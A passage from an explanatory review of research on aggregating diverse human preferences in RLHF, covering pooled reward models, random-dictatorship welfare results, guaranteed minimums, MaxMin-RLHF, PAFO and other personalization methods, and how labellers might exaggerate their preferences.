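| "Majority" group | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| "Minority" group 1 | 41.2% | 68.8% |
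| "Minority" group 2 | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Gap between best and worst | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

Gopinadh and colleagues conclude that averaging lets a majority dominate, but their design does not really test this, because all three groups were the same size. The pooled model's overall accuracy was also below the 50 percent expected from a coin toss, so it served people badly overall and is a weak baseline. With a quarter of the raters held out for testing, each group's accuracy was measured on only about five simulated people, so the narrower gap could be due to chance. The rise in overall accuracy is more convincing. It shows that one set of scores cannot fit people who want opposite things, as in the last bus example.

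The researchers acknowledge that results from their controlled setting may not generalize. They fixed the number of clusters and tested only the reward models, without using them to train a language model.

Gârbacea would go further and adapt the model to each user, arguing that people with unusual preferences would gain and nobody else would lose. This is plausible for a choice like the length of an answer, which affects only the person reading it. But adapting the model to each user does not help the tenant, because the landlord would get an assistant even better suited to the landlord's wishes. When one decision affects many people, such as who receives a donated kidney, somebody has to combine their preferences.

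### Answering like a random labeller

Wojtowicz and colleagues model these shared decisions as a series of choices between two options, where an AI system picks each option with the probability that its fitted scores imply. They prove that pooled RLHF gives every person the same expected welfare as a much simpler procedure, which picks one of each question's labellers at random and follows that labeller's choice.

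The proof assumes that the mix of questions is the same in use as in training, and that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, such as a patient's age or time on the waiting list. Fitting the reward model makes the average features of the options it picks match those of the options labellers picked. Because utility is a weighted sum of features, each person's average utility is then the same under the model's picks as under the labellers' picks.

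In the earlier 70/30 example, the majority prefers option X by 1 unit, the minority prefers Y by 10 units, and everyone always votes for what they prefer. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare relative to a coin toss between the options, so anyone with negative welfare would do better with a system that chose at random.

| Rule | Chance of X | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
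| Coin toss | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random labeller | 70% | +0.2 | −2 | −0.46 |
| Always the higher score | 100% | +0.5 | −5 | −1.15 |
| Utilitarian optimum | 0% | −0.5 | +5 | +1.15 |

The random labeller picks the minority's preferred option 30 percent of the time, but a system that always picks the higher-scoring option, using the same scores, never does. Wojtowicz and colleagues derive the general pattern that making a system more decisive helps people whose preferences agree with its scores and hurts those whose preferences disagree with them.

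When labellers always vote for what they prefer and each has the same share of the labels on every question, pooled RLHF becomes a random dictatorship, in which one person chosen at random decides. This removes the incentive to misreport, because a false vote can only make the system less likely to do what the voter wants. In the medicine example, misreporting helped because the system always chose the highest-scoring answer. But the welfare a random dictatorship produces can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the optimum. The worst case resembles the table, with a small group that cares intensely about something and an overwhelming majority that weakly wants the opposite.

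Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find this pattern in real choices from four settings. The losses were still large, and larger where people disagreed more. The margin in the table is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a question, so a margin of 1 means everyone agrees.

| Dataset | Welfare lost by random dictatorship | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
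| Answers from language models (Community Alignment) | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Charitable food distribution | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

They also estimated how each of the 2,387 annotators in Community Alignment would fare under different rules. Pooled RLHF, the random dictatorship and the utilitarian optimum each left some of them worse off than a coin toss would. The utilitarian optimum uses estimates of everybody's preferences and accounts for intensity by construction, so better measurement would not protect everyone. In the example above, it leaves the majority at −0.5 because the minority has more to gain.

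### Guaranteed minimums as extra weight

A developer who wants to rule out such harm can maximize average welfare on the condition that nobody falls below a set minimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this is equivalent to maximizing a weighted sum of people's welfare. People who would be above the minimum anyway get no extra weight, and the others get just enough to keep them from falling below it.

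Suppose nobody in the example may fall below −0.2. The system must then choose X 30 percent of the time, which leaves the majority at −0.2 and the minority at +2. Average welfare drops from 1.15 to 0.46. The majority's total weight has to rise from 0.7 to 3, where its 1 unit counts as much as the minority's 10 units at a weight of 0.3.

The extra weight of 2.3 is also how much the average falls for each unit added to the guaranteed minimum, so raising the minimum by another 0.1 lowers the average by 0.23. With a minimum of zero, the coin toss is the only option left, and the whole gain disappears. A system that faces many questions can raise the minimum with a smaller loss, because it can favor the people it must protect on the questions that matter most to them and least to everybody else. But the loss per unit never shrinks as the minimum rises, and it usually grows.

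The minimum can be the same level for everyone, or a fixed percentage of the best each person could get. Setting it as high as possible for everybody gives a version of maximin, the rule that the training method MaxMin-RLHF applies to groups.

In the Community Alignment data, the guarantee kept everyone at or above the chosen level. The average fell as the minimum rose, and a few annotators accounted for most of the decline. If one of them left the dataset, everyone else would gain, because the system would no longer have to protect that person. A developer who promises a minimum to everyone in the data therefore has a reason to leave out the most demanding people, so the value of the guarantee depends on the rule for deciding who must be included.

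### What linear utility leaves out

The guarantee also depends on the features used. If the wheelchair user in the earlier example cares mostly about ramps, and no feature records them, the calculation can place that person safely above the minimum when they are far below it. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are only approximate when the features omit something people care about, or when training changes how the model represents its options. They used 15 features, chosen to be easy to interpret, to describe the answers in Community Alignment, and did not claim that 15 are enough in practice.

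A weighted sum of features can represent nonlinear preferences, because the features can include squares and products. When the researchers added squares, their accuracy in predicting people's choices rose from 87.8 to 89.1 percent for kidney allocation. Predictions got worse for food distribution and trolley problems, probably because each person had made too few choices to fit the extra terms. In Community Alignment, accuracy improved but the predicted probabilities became less reliable.

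Treating utilities as linear when they included squared terms would have reduced total welfare by at most 4 percent in any of the four datasets. Individual results were less stable. In Community Alignment, estimates of each annotator's welfare from the linear and squared versions had a correlation of 0.79. The evidence that some people do worse than a coin toss is therefore stronger than the evidence about which people do.

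Another difficulty is that each person's utilities come from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to their own choices, so the less consistently someone chooses, the weaker their preferences appear. But people also choose inconsistently because they are tired, in a hurry or reading in their second language. The utilitarian optimum would then give them less influence than their interests deserve, even though the developer had asked them and counted them equally.

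## Training for the worst-off group

A developer with no particular minimum in mind can instead keep training a model for whichever group it serves worst. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) was the first full attempt to do this with a language model. It sorts labellers into groups, fits a reward model to each group, and trains one assistant to raise the lowest group score.

### How badly one reward model must fit

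The case for separate reward models starts from a lower bound on the error of a pooled one. Take a group that makes up a share η of the labellers. The parameters of the pooled reward model differ from those that would fit the group by at least

ε(1 − η) / 4D

D is an upper limit on the size of the numbers that describe an answer, and ε measures how distinctive the group is. ε is the distance between the group's preferences and those of another group, chosen as a reference point, minus the distance from that reference point to the furthest remaining group. With only two groups, ε is the distance between their preferences.

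Suppose 90 percent of a minority and 10 percent of a majority would pick answer A, a gap ε of 0.8, and the majority has ten times as many labellers. The pooled model learns the overall rate of about 17 percent, which is 0.8 × 10/11, or 73 percentage points, below the minority's own rate. A Bradley-Terry model's predictions can change only a limited amount for a given change in its parameters, so an error this large in the predictions implies a large error in the parameters.

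A second theorem extends the bound to the finished assistant. It gives a minimum for how much less reward the group gets from the pooled assistant than it would get from one trained for that group alone. This minimum again grows with ε and with 1 − η.

Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but the bound only doubles as a group shrinks from half the labellers to almost none. The bound is also uninformative about groups in the middle of the range. If three groups pick answer A 90, 50 and 10 percent of the time, ε is negative for the middle group, because one of the outer groups is always further from the reference point.

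Giving each group its own reward model removes this error but not the conflict between groups. Everyone still gets the same assistant, so if two groups want opposite things from the same answer, at least one of them will be disappointed. Maximin handles this conflict by training the assistant to make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible.

### The training loop

The method has five steps:

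1. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each.
2. Each labeller joins the group whose reward model gives the highest probability to all the choices that labeller made.
3. The developer refits each reward model to its own labellers, and repeats steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.
4. The developer calculates the average score of the assistant's answers under each reward model and finds the lowest.
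5. The developer adjusts the assistant slightly to raise that score, with a penalty for straying from its earlier behaviour, and returns to step 4.

Step 4 compares score levels between groups, but preferences between answers don't determine those levels by themselves. Suppose the assistant's answers average 2 under the first group's reward model and 3 under the second's. Adding 2 to every score in the first model changes none of its predictions, because a Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores. But the second group now counts as the worst off, so the assistant is trained for them instead.

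The developer therefore has to choose a zero point for each group. One option is to use the average score that the untrained model's answers get from that group. Maximin would then favour the group that had gained least from training, which may not be the group that is worst served overall.

### Tests with simulated annotators

The first test used GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews. Eighty percent of the simulated labellers wanted positive reviews and 20 percent wanted short ones. Pooled training produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. This was an easy case because the two goals are compatible and neither group cared much about what the other wanted.

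The larger test used Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and three pairs of groups with different preferences. GPT-4 simulated 40 annotators in each group, 30 for training and 10 for testing. After four rounds of sorting, every annotator was in the right group. GPT-4 then judged the trained models' answers to 50 prompts against those of the original Tulu2-7B.

| Win rate against the original model | MaxMin-RLHF | Pooled training, 1:1 | Pooled training, 10:1 |
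|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, majority | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| First pair, minority | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Second pair, majority | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Second pair, minority | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Third pair, majority | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| Third pair, minority | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

When the majority had ten times as many labellers, all three minorities had win rates below 50 percent. GPT-4 judged that pooled training had left them with a worse assistant than no further training.

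Comparing 60.0 with 45.1 percent overstates what the method achieved. MaxMin-RLHF learned its groups from an even mix of users, so the fair comparison is with pooled training at 1:1. On that comparison, the minorities gain 8, 2 and 3 points. With only 50 prompts, the two smaller gains could be due to chance. The results also don't show whether the sorting would find a group that supplied only one labeller in eleven.

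### The same results under three rules

Before training any assistant, Chakraborty and colleagues measured how accurately a pooled reward model predicted each group's choices in the first pair. If we treat a group's accuracy as the welfare level of everyone in it, and assume that each group makes up the same share of users as of labellers, we can calculate the equally distributed equivalent under each rule, as shown in the table.

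| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Average weighted by group size | γ = 2 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 | 0.668 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.648 | 0.625 | 0.488 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.685 | 0.667 | 0.452 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.689 | 0.673 | 0.420 |

From the first row to the last, the minority's accuracy falls by 40 percent. The weighted average barely changes, the γ = 2 equivalent falls by 2 percent, and the minimum falls by 37 percent. From the second row to the last, the average and the γ = 2 equivalent both rise even though the minority does worse, because the minority makes up a smaller share of people.

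A rule with γ = 2 reacts so little because the minority is small. A minority member at an accuracy of 0.42 has 2.9 times the weight of a majority member at 0.716, but the majority has ten times as many members. At γ = 2, a small gain to everyone in a group that makes up one-eleventh of the population outweighs the same gain to everyone else only if the group's accuracy is below about 32 percent of theirs. Here that threshold is about 0.23, well below the minority's actual 0.42.

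However, 0.5 is a more natural zero point for accuracy than 0, because a coin toss gets half the comparisons right. A reward model with zero accuracy would always predict the wrong choice, so the developer could reverse its scores to predict the group's choices perfectly. Measured from 0.5, the majority in the last row is at 0.216 and the minority is at −0.08.

The formula for γ = 2 doesn't work when a level is negative. It would give an equivalent accuracy of 0.83, higher than either group's. If the developer counts everything at or below chance as zero, the equivalent is 0.5, the same as a coin toss for everybody. Even if the minority's accuracy were 0.51, the equivalent would be only 0.575. So the same rule can treat the minority's loss as trivial or nearly total, depending on the zero point.

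The minority's shares of users and labellers also matter. Suppose half of the users belong to the minority but only one labeller in eleven does, because the developer recruited from the wrong places. The average then falls from 0.686 to 0.568, and the equivalent at γ = 2, with zero accuracy as the zero point, falls to 0.529. A developer who weights the results by labellers instead of users will miss this loss.

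None of these figures measures welfare. Accuracy gives the same weight to a comparison between two almost equally good answers as to one between helpful and dangerous medical advice. It also describes the reward model, not the assistant people use. Someone whose preferences the reward model predicts no better than chance may still benefit a lot from the assistant, for instance when they ask a factual question and, like everyone else, want the correct answer. The rescored table shows how the rules treat unequal numbers, but not how much worse off the minority was.

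### Choosing whose labels to collect

A developer can also prioritize poorly served people earlier, when deciding whose preferences to record. Using a language model to predict which answer someone with a given profile would prefer costs much less than asking them, but the predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition, a method for allocating a limited number of human labels to correct those predictions.

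Each person's level is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels that represent them. A human label counts as free of error. The objective is an Atkinson function of that level plus 0.5, and the developer can also give extra weight to a chosen group. The value of one more human label is then roughly

expected error removed × the person's weight × (level + 0.5)^(−γ)

Nobody knows the errors before collecting the labels, so three larger language models estimate them. The procedure collects the label with the highest estimated value, updates that person's level and repeats. Because each label lowers the value of the next one for the same person, this procedure is exactly optimal for the estimated errors.

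Ding and colleagues tested the procedure on synthetic people from four regions, using true labels for 20 percent of the comparisons and labels predicted by a small model for the rest. They compared the resulting assistants with one trained only on predicted labels and one trained only on true labels. With double weight on a chosen group and a γ of 6, the assistants trained on the mix closed 75 to 86 percent of the gap in average performance between the other two.

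That result was with Qwen3-4B, where the gap was less than 2 percentage points. With Llama-3.1-8B, tested on two of the regions, the gap was about 6 points and the procedure recovered only 28 to 33 percent of it, though the absolute gain was larger, at about 2 points. The share recovered therefore depends heavily on how much the model had to gain from true labels.

Changing the welfare function clearly changed which labels the procedure bought. Before training, the setting with double weight and γ = 6 raised the chosen group's level by about 4 points and lowered the average by 0.1 to 0.2 points, compared with maximizing the plain average. After training, the difference nearly disappeared. Across four welfare settings in two regions, no measure of performance on the people in the training data varied by more than 0.13 points. Using the procedure instead of buying labels at random improved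 every such measure by at least 0.37 points.

One likely reason is that everyone shares the same assistant, so a label from one person also teaches it about others. Consistent with this, people whose labels were never available for purchase also benefited. Another likely reason is that the levels were close together. Before any purchases, the average was about 0.82 and the worst-served tenth were at about 0.77. Adding 0.5 to both moves them further from zero, so even at γ = 6 someone in the worst-served tenth has only about 1.25 times the weight of an average person. Without the added 0.5, the ratio would be nearly 1.5. The choice of welfare function might therefore matter more where one group's level is close to zero.

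When the developer targeted the tenth of people with the lowest estimated levels, the purchased labels raised that group's level by more than 3 points. But other people took their place at the bottom, and the level of those who ended up in the worst-served tenth was 0.2 to 0.6 points lower than when the developer maximized the average.

### Helping a minority at nobody's expense

Maximin would accept a large loss for the majority in return for a small gain to the worst-off group. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) aims instead for a Pareto improvement, in which some group gains and none loses. It works with personalized reward models, which receive information about the user along with the prompt and so can score the same answer differently for different people.

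Personalization does not solve the problem by itself. A personalized model can give different groups different answers, but it still learns from everybody's comparisons together, and most of those come from people with common preferences. Zhao and colleagues compared several methods on two datasets, Personal-LLM and DSP. In Personal-LLM, the minority was the 15 percent of users whose preferences had the least support from others. In DSP, it was three types of user, each making up 5 percent of the population.

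| Accuracy of the reward model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Group Preference Optimization (personalized) | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| Personalized-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Extra weight on the minority | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

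On Personal-LLM, one of the personalized methods was much worse for the minority than a single shared model. Extra weight helped both minorities, but on DSP the majority scored 2 points lower than with Personalized-RLHF.

PAFO first trains a personalized model on everyone's data, and this model mostly learns the majority's preferences. It then trains a separate copy further on each minority's data to produce a specialist for that group. Finally, it trains one model to reproduce the output of whichever specialist matches the user, while also learning from the user's actual choices. The developer needs to know each user's group during training but not afterwards.

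On Personal-LLM, PAFO raised accuracy for the minority from 70.3 to 75.0 percent without lowering it for the majority. That was a little over a quarter of the way to the 86.7 percent that the minority's specialist achieved for the same group, though the specialist's accuracy for the majority dropped to 74.5 percent.

Requiring that nobody lose protects the well off as strictly as the badly off, as it did when the planner had to hold omitted people at their starting levels. If nine-tenths of users are at 90 and the rest are at 30, a developer who accepts only Pareto improvements must reject an alternative that puts the two groups at 89 and 70. PAFO's results suggest looking first for gains without losers, but they don't establish what to do when no such gains remain.

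### Other forms of personalization

A developer can also change how training rewards the assistant. Standard group relative policy optimization, a common training method, judges each answer against others generated at the same time. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) instead judges each answer against past rewards from the user's own group. If answers usually earn 0.8 from a majority and 0.3 from a minority, an answer that earns 0.4 from a minority user counts as better than usual for that group, though it might count as poor when compared with answers written for the majority.

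The change raised accuracy from 63.8 to 65.8 percent in a test where the assistant had to pick which of four films a person would watch next. Unlike MaxMin-RLHF, the method doesn't need to compare reward levels between groups, because it measures each group's rewards from that group's own average. This also means it gives no priority to the worst off. It reinforces an above-average answer as strongly for a group with an average reward of 0.3 as for one with an average of 0.8.

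If the developer doesn't know which group a user belongs to, the assistant can offer several answers and let the user choose. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, calculate that with k answers, the best possible guarantee is a k/(k+1) probability that a randomly chosen user will like at least one of them as much as any rival model's single answer. This probability is 50 percent with one answer and 90 percent with nine.

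Small groups need many answers before the guarantee helps them. If one user in eleven has a favourite answer that nobody else prefers, a guarantee of k/(k+1) with k answers allows the assistant to omit that favourite every time until k reaches 11. Guaranteeing an even chance of seeing it takes 21 answers. The assistant must also produce varied answers, and Cai and Zheng prove that Nash learning can fail to do this because it may settle on one answer that the majority prefers and repeat it.

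As with the landlord's letter, neither approach helps people on the receiving end of somebody else's answer.

### Missing and misidentified groups

A concave objective can protect only the groups that appear in the data and are correctly identified by the developer. Suppose three groups have welfare levels of 70, 60 and 20, but the third supplied no labels. MaxMin-RLHF will treat the second group as the worst off, so a change that raises the second group to 65 and lowers the third to 10 will count as an improvement. A higher γ will not help, because it only reweights the levels the developer has measured.

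MaxMin-RLHF can also miss a group whose members are in the data. It sorts people by their choices, so it may never separate those who agree with others about most answers but have far more at stake in a few. Students who need a Pell Grant, for example, may like the same advice as other applicants on everything except financial aid. The developer could ask about income, but would first have to suspect that it mattered.

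#### Small groups and noise

A group with few labellers can look badly served just by chance. Suppose ten groups each have a true accuracy of 70 percent, and the developer tests each on 25 comparisons. The lowest measured accuracy will typically be about 56 percent. Maximin would direct all the training at the group with that result, although it is no worse off than the rest. With 2,500 comparisons per group, the lowest figure would be about 69 percent and the mistake would matter much less.

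More labels from small groups are therefore the best remedy, where the developer can get them. Another remedy is to distrust unusual answers. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) describes training reward models for seven countries, starting from a global model. The training used mainly comparisons in which a country's labellers disagreed with the global model, and gave less weight to stronger disagreements, which might reflect labelling errors instead of cultural differences. If the global model scored the answer a labeller rejected 3 points above the one they chose, that comparison might count for only a twentieth of its normal weight.

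For one of Oh and colleagues' two global models, the tuned version of this method had an average accuracy of 63.4 percent across the seven countries, against 62.1 percent for ordinary training on each country's data. But on the comparisons they classed as truly specific to a country, its accuracy was only 28.7 percent, against 27.4 percent for ordinary training. They do not regard this as a failure, since a model that did very well on these comparisons might be biased towards extreme views. However, the method cannot distinguish careless labellers from people whose culture differs sharply from the mainstream, and it reduces the influence of both.

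#### Where to draw the boundaries

A group's average can hide its worst-off members. Suppose one group has 90 people with a welfare of 70 and ten with a welfare of 20, for an average of 65, while everyone in a second group is at 60. Maximin applied to the group averages will favour the second group, even though the ten worst-off people are in the first. Smaller groups would reveal them, but each group would then have fewer labels and noisier estimates.

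The available tests give some reassurance. Wang and colleagues found that training with ten groups worked better than training with one. Zhao and colleagues moved the cut-off for belonging to the minority from 10 to 20 percent of users, and PAFO outperformed Personalized-RLHF for both minority and majority at each setting. But these results measure performance for groups the developers defined, so they cannot show whether someone within a group was doing badly.

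Ding and colleagues avoid part of the problem by applying the concave function to each person separately, so a group average can't conceal people who are badly served. But this requires an estimate of every individual's level, and their results for the worst-served tenth show how easily those estimates can miss the people who end up at the bottom. A developer who must use groups could at least check the results with people grouped in several ways, such as by country, income or type of preference, and look into any group that does badly.

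#### Groups that exaggerate

Maximin also rewards a group for appearing worse off than it is. Suppose a majority wants answers of 400 words and a minority wants 600, and each person loses one unit of well-being for every 100 words an answer is over or under the length they want. Maximin gives everyone 500 words. If the minority claims to want 800, maximin gives everyone 600, the length the minority actually wants. The exaggeration works however small the minority is. Under a utilitarian sum, the majority would get its 400 words whatever the minority claimed.

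The majority can respond by claiming to want 200 words, which brings the answer back to 500 but leaves the developer with false data from both sides. People can also exploit a guaranteed minimum by falsely claiming to be below it. Following a randomly chosen labeller removes the incentive to lie, but it lowers welfare by the amount Wojtowicz and colleagues measured.

Labellers would need to coordinate to exaggerate. They see one pair of answers at a time, and each would have to keep choosing longer answers than they wanted without knowing how much the others were exaggerating. A company or political campaign that supplied many labellers could manage this more easily than a scattered minority. The tests of MaxMin-RLHF don't show whether labellers would exaggerate, because GPT-4 played the annotators and had no stake in the answers.
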